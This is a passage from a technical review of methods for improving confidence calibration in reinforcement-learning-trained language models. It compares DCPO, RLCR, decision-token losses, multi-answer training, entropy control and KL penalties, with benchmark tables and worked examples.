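Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation), avoids this interference by calculating two advantages for each response. Reasoning and answer tokens get the usual advantage for correctness. Tokens that state the confidence get an advantage based on how far that confidence is from a target, which is halfway between the answer's result (1 or 0) and the accuracy of its group. If two of eight answers are right, the target is 0.625 for a right answer and 0.125 for a wrong one.

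Including the group's accuracy makes the target less noisy. The average of eight results has an eighth of the variance of a single result, which can only be 0 or 1. GRPO already samples the group, so this requires no extra answers or labels.

The table shows averages over five maths benchmarks for Qwen3-8B. PCE counts only overconfidence.

| | Accuracy | ECE | PCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 |
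| GRPO, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 |
| GRPO with a small classifier | 60.4% | 0.271 | 0.222 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.126 |

DCPO and RLCR are almost equally well calibrated, so DCPO's main advantage is accuracy. Ma and colleagues conclude that RLCR trades accuracy for calibration, but the size of the loss depends on the prompt used for GRPO. RLCR scored 3.9 points below GRPO with an ordinary prompt, but only 0.9 points below GRPO with a prompt that also requested a confidence level. Compared with that second version of GRPO, RLCR scored higher on three of the five benchmarks and lower on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, which have 30 problems each.

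The results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are stronger evidence of a trade-off. On MATH problems, it scored 36.3% after GRPO, 28.8% after RLCR and 36.5% after DCPO. It had solved only 21.4% before training, so the problems were hard for it, and the lower score under RLCR fits the weaker incentive on hard problems. On code, Qwen3-8B averaged 51.4% with GRPO, 48.2% with RLCR and 51.5% with DCPO.

Ma and colleagues tested whether separating the rewards matters by running DCPO without the separation. Accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. RLCR also combines accuracy and calibration in one reward, yet its ECE was 0.139, so combining them cannot fully explain the higher ECE in DCPO without separation.

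Damani and colleagues had tried something similar to DCPO, taking a finished RLVR model and applying a calibration reward only to the tokens of its analysis and confidence. On HotpotQA, this gave an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.53, both worse than RLCR's 0.03 and 0.69. The late start of the calibration training may explain the difference, because DCPO trains both parts together from the beginning.

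Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's confidence reward, which is based on absolute error, isn't a proper scoring rule. If six of eight answers are right and the model can't tell which, the targets are 0.875 for the right answers and 0.375 for the wrong ones. The average absolute error is smallest when the model reports a confidence of 0.875, the more common target, although the true chance of being right is 0.75. DCPO's low measured ECE suggests that this bias is small compared with the overconfidence DCPO removes.

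### Correcting the decision token

For multiple-choice questions and content moderation, the probability of the token giving the decision can serve as the model's confidence, so the model doesn't need to write one. Yaldiz and colleagues found that this token mostly copies the conclusion of the reasoning, with a probability close to 1. They therefore exclude it from the GRPO update and train it with a separate loss. If the decision is right, the loss pushes its probability towards 1. If it is wrong, the loss pushes the probabilities of all the options towards equality. The loss doesn't push the chosen option below the others, because the model might then reason to one option and output another.

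The table shows accuracy and ECE for Qwen3-8B.

| Dataset | GRPO | GRPO with decision-token loss |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 83.8%, 0.148 | 82.4%, 0.106 |
| OpenBookQA | 94.4%, 0.049 | 95.6%, 0.018 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.8%, 0.107 | 88.5%, 0.071 |
| XSTest | 86.2%, 0.135 | 88.7%, 0.064 |

Across three model sizes, the largest loss of accuracy was 2.7 points, for the 4B model on CommonsenseQA. The method adds no extra text and almost no computation. But it requires a fixed set of options, so it can't be used directly for essays or open questions.

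Even at its minimum, the loss also leaves the model somewhat overconfident. With K options and a true chance p of being right, the loss is lowest when the model gives its chosen option a probability of p + (1 − p) ÷ K. For a safe-or-unsafe decision that is right 80% of the time, that probability is 90%. Pushing the probabilities towards equality after mistakes therefore reduces overconfidence but doesn't fully calibrate the model.

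### Several answers in one response

RLCR improves calibration on a single answer but doesn't reward the model for considering others. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one response, each with its own probability. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. If a question has only one correct answer, the first part of the reward is 1 when any of the three is right, so it trains pass@3 directly.

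They tested the idea on medical diagnosis, where several conditions may fit the symptoms, on the modified HotpotQA, and on short programming problems. The table compares three samples from a model trained to give one answer with one response from a model trained to give three. Neither model received a reward for calibration.

| | Correct answers per set | Accuracy of top answer | Tokens per set |
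|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.62 → 0.79 | 50% → 42% | 1,191 → 677 |
| HotpotQA | 0.17 → 0.27 | 19% → 19% | 1,466 → 544 |
| Programming | 0.98 → 1.35 | 29% → 49% | 512 → 235 |

One long response takes less computation than three separate ones because the model doesn't repeat its reasoning. In 30 answers per question, the model trained to give sets of answers produced about eight distinct answers, compared with four for the model trained to give one. The programming result probably overstates the benefit, because the untrained model already reached 34% when asked for three programs, so the model trained to give one answer was a weak baseline.

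On diagnosis, the top answer became less accurate. The reward counts correct answers anywhere in the set, so it doesn't encourage the model to put the best one first. A user who wants a single diagnosis would do better with the ordinary model.

Adding the calibration reward worked well for diagnosis, where the top answer's ECE was 0.01, compared with 0.02 for single-answer RLCR. On HotpotQA, it did worse than single-answer RLCR, with an ECE of 0.31 compared with 0.13. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three probabilities add up to 100%, although its three answers included the right one less than 30% of the time.

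### Keeping entropy up

Other methods try to keep ordinary samples varied by changing how training updates the token probabilities. The simplest raises PPO's upper clipping limit, for example from 20% to 28%, which gives unlikely tokens more room to gain probability.

Jin and colleagues compared many such changes on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Clip-Cov, from Cui and colleagues, blocks updates to a few of the tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy. Positive-advantage reweighting gives less weight to tokens from successful attempts when entropy falls below a target. The last accuracy column averages a coding benchmark and an instruction-following benchmark.

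| | Maths accuracy | Maths pass@64 | Token entropy | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 45.0% | 71.3% | 0.018 | 21.1% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 44.1% | 74.4% | 0.118 | 19.0% |
| Higher upper limit | 44.0% | 73.8% | 0.539 | 18.6% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 45.4% | 73.8% | 0.309 | 18.0% |
| Clip-Cov | 45.0% | 75.8% | 0.209 | 19.5% |
| Positive-advantage reweighting | 45.7% | 73.2% | 0.187 | 19.4% |

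These changes raised pass@64 on maths by about two to five points and barely affected maths accuracy, but they lowered accuracy on other tasks by 1.6 to 3.1 points. Runs with more entropy didn't reliably solve more problems. Clip-Cov had the best pass@64 with less than half the entropy of the run with the higher clipping limit.

The variety of the training data also affects entropy. Jin and colleagues trained the model on subsets drawn from a set of about 17,000 problems, and smaller or more uniform subsets generally left it with lower entropy. But a subset of 616 problems gave about the same accuracy as the full set, so a developer who measured only accuracy could cut the data drastically without noticing the effect on entropy.

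Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, vary the clipping limits with each token's probability. For unlikely tokens, loosening the upper limit raises entropy by letting training make successful tokens more probable, while loosening the lower limit reduces entropy by letting training suppress unsuccessful ones further. They schedule these changes, for example raising entropy early so that the model explores and lowering it later so that its output becomes stable. They report less entropy collapse and higher benchmark scores than with fixed limits.

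Entropy control may also improve calibration. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised the average log-probability of both right and wrong responses and narrowed the gap between them. An entropy bonus reduced both effects. The smaller rise follows almost by definition, because the average log-probability of a model's own tokens is minus its token entropy. The effect on the gap is better evidence, because a narrower gap means the probabilities distinguish right from wrong responses less well.

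Raising the clipping limit alone is probably not enough. Ma and colleagues list the 28% limit among their training settings, and their GRPO model's confidence still rose above 0.98.

### Could a KL penalty do the same job?

In theory, a KL penalty preserves the relative odds of different correct answers, but Yue and colleagues found that a fixed penalty lowered pass@128. The penalty also requires running the frozen starting model on every response.

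A KL penalty can also work against a calibration reward by keeping the model close to its original behavior. Suppose a model states 100% confidence on 97% of attempts and 60% confidence on the other 3%, when its true chance of being correct is 60%. Under RLCR, stating 60% gets 0.16 more reward on average. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy divides the odds of stating 100% by exp(0.16 ÷ 0.05), or about 25. The odds fall from 32 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1, so the model still states 100% on 57% of attempts. If the reward were ten times larger, as in Tulu 3, the penalty would have little effect. Developers who combine a KL penalty with a calibration reward therefore have to choose β and the reward scale together.

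### Tests on open models and full recipes

Only one of the main methods has a published test on an OLMo model among these studies, and none has one on Tulu 3.

| Method | Models tested |
|---|---|
| RLCR | Qwen2.5, Qwen3, OLMo 2 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Gemma 4 |
| DCPO | Qwen3, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Decision-token loss | Qwen3 |
| Multi-answer training | Qwen3 |
| Jin and colleagues' entropy control | Qwen2.5-Math, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
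| Probability-dependent clipping | Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math |

OLMo 2 7B Instruct had already gone through SFT, DPO and RLVR when Damani and colleagues trained it further on HotpotQA. Plain RLVR and RLCR reached almost the same accuracy, 61.7% and 61.3%, but ECE was 0.38 after RLVR and 0.09 after RLCR. On the six other datasets, ECE was 0.48 after RLVR and 0.20 after RLCR, and RLCR was 1.5 points less accurate. A model that has finished a full training recipe can therefore still learn to state better-calibrated confidence. Damani and colleagues didn't test whether the extra training harmed the conversation skills and safety that the recipe's earlier stages had trained.

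None of these studies uses a calibration reward in a complete sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR. The order could matter because DPO more than doubled Tulu 3's high-confidence errors, so in a recipe like Apertus 1.5, where DPO comes after reinforcement learning, it might undo the improvement in calibration. The ceiling on the DPO margin might limit this effect, but it acts on token probabilities, while RLCR trains stated confidence.

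The main rewards in the released Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 recipes don't score confidence. The last training stage of Tulu 3 8B took 520 GPU-hours. Researchers could rerun that stage with RLCR's reward and compare the result with the released model.
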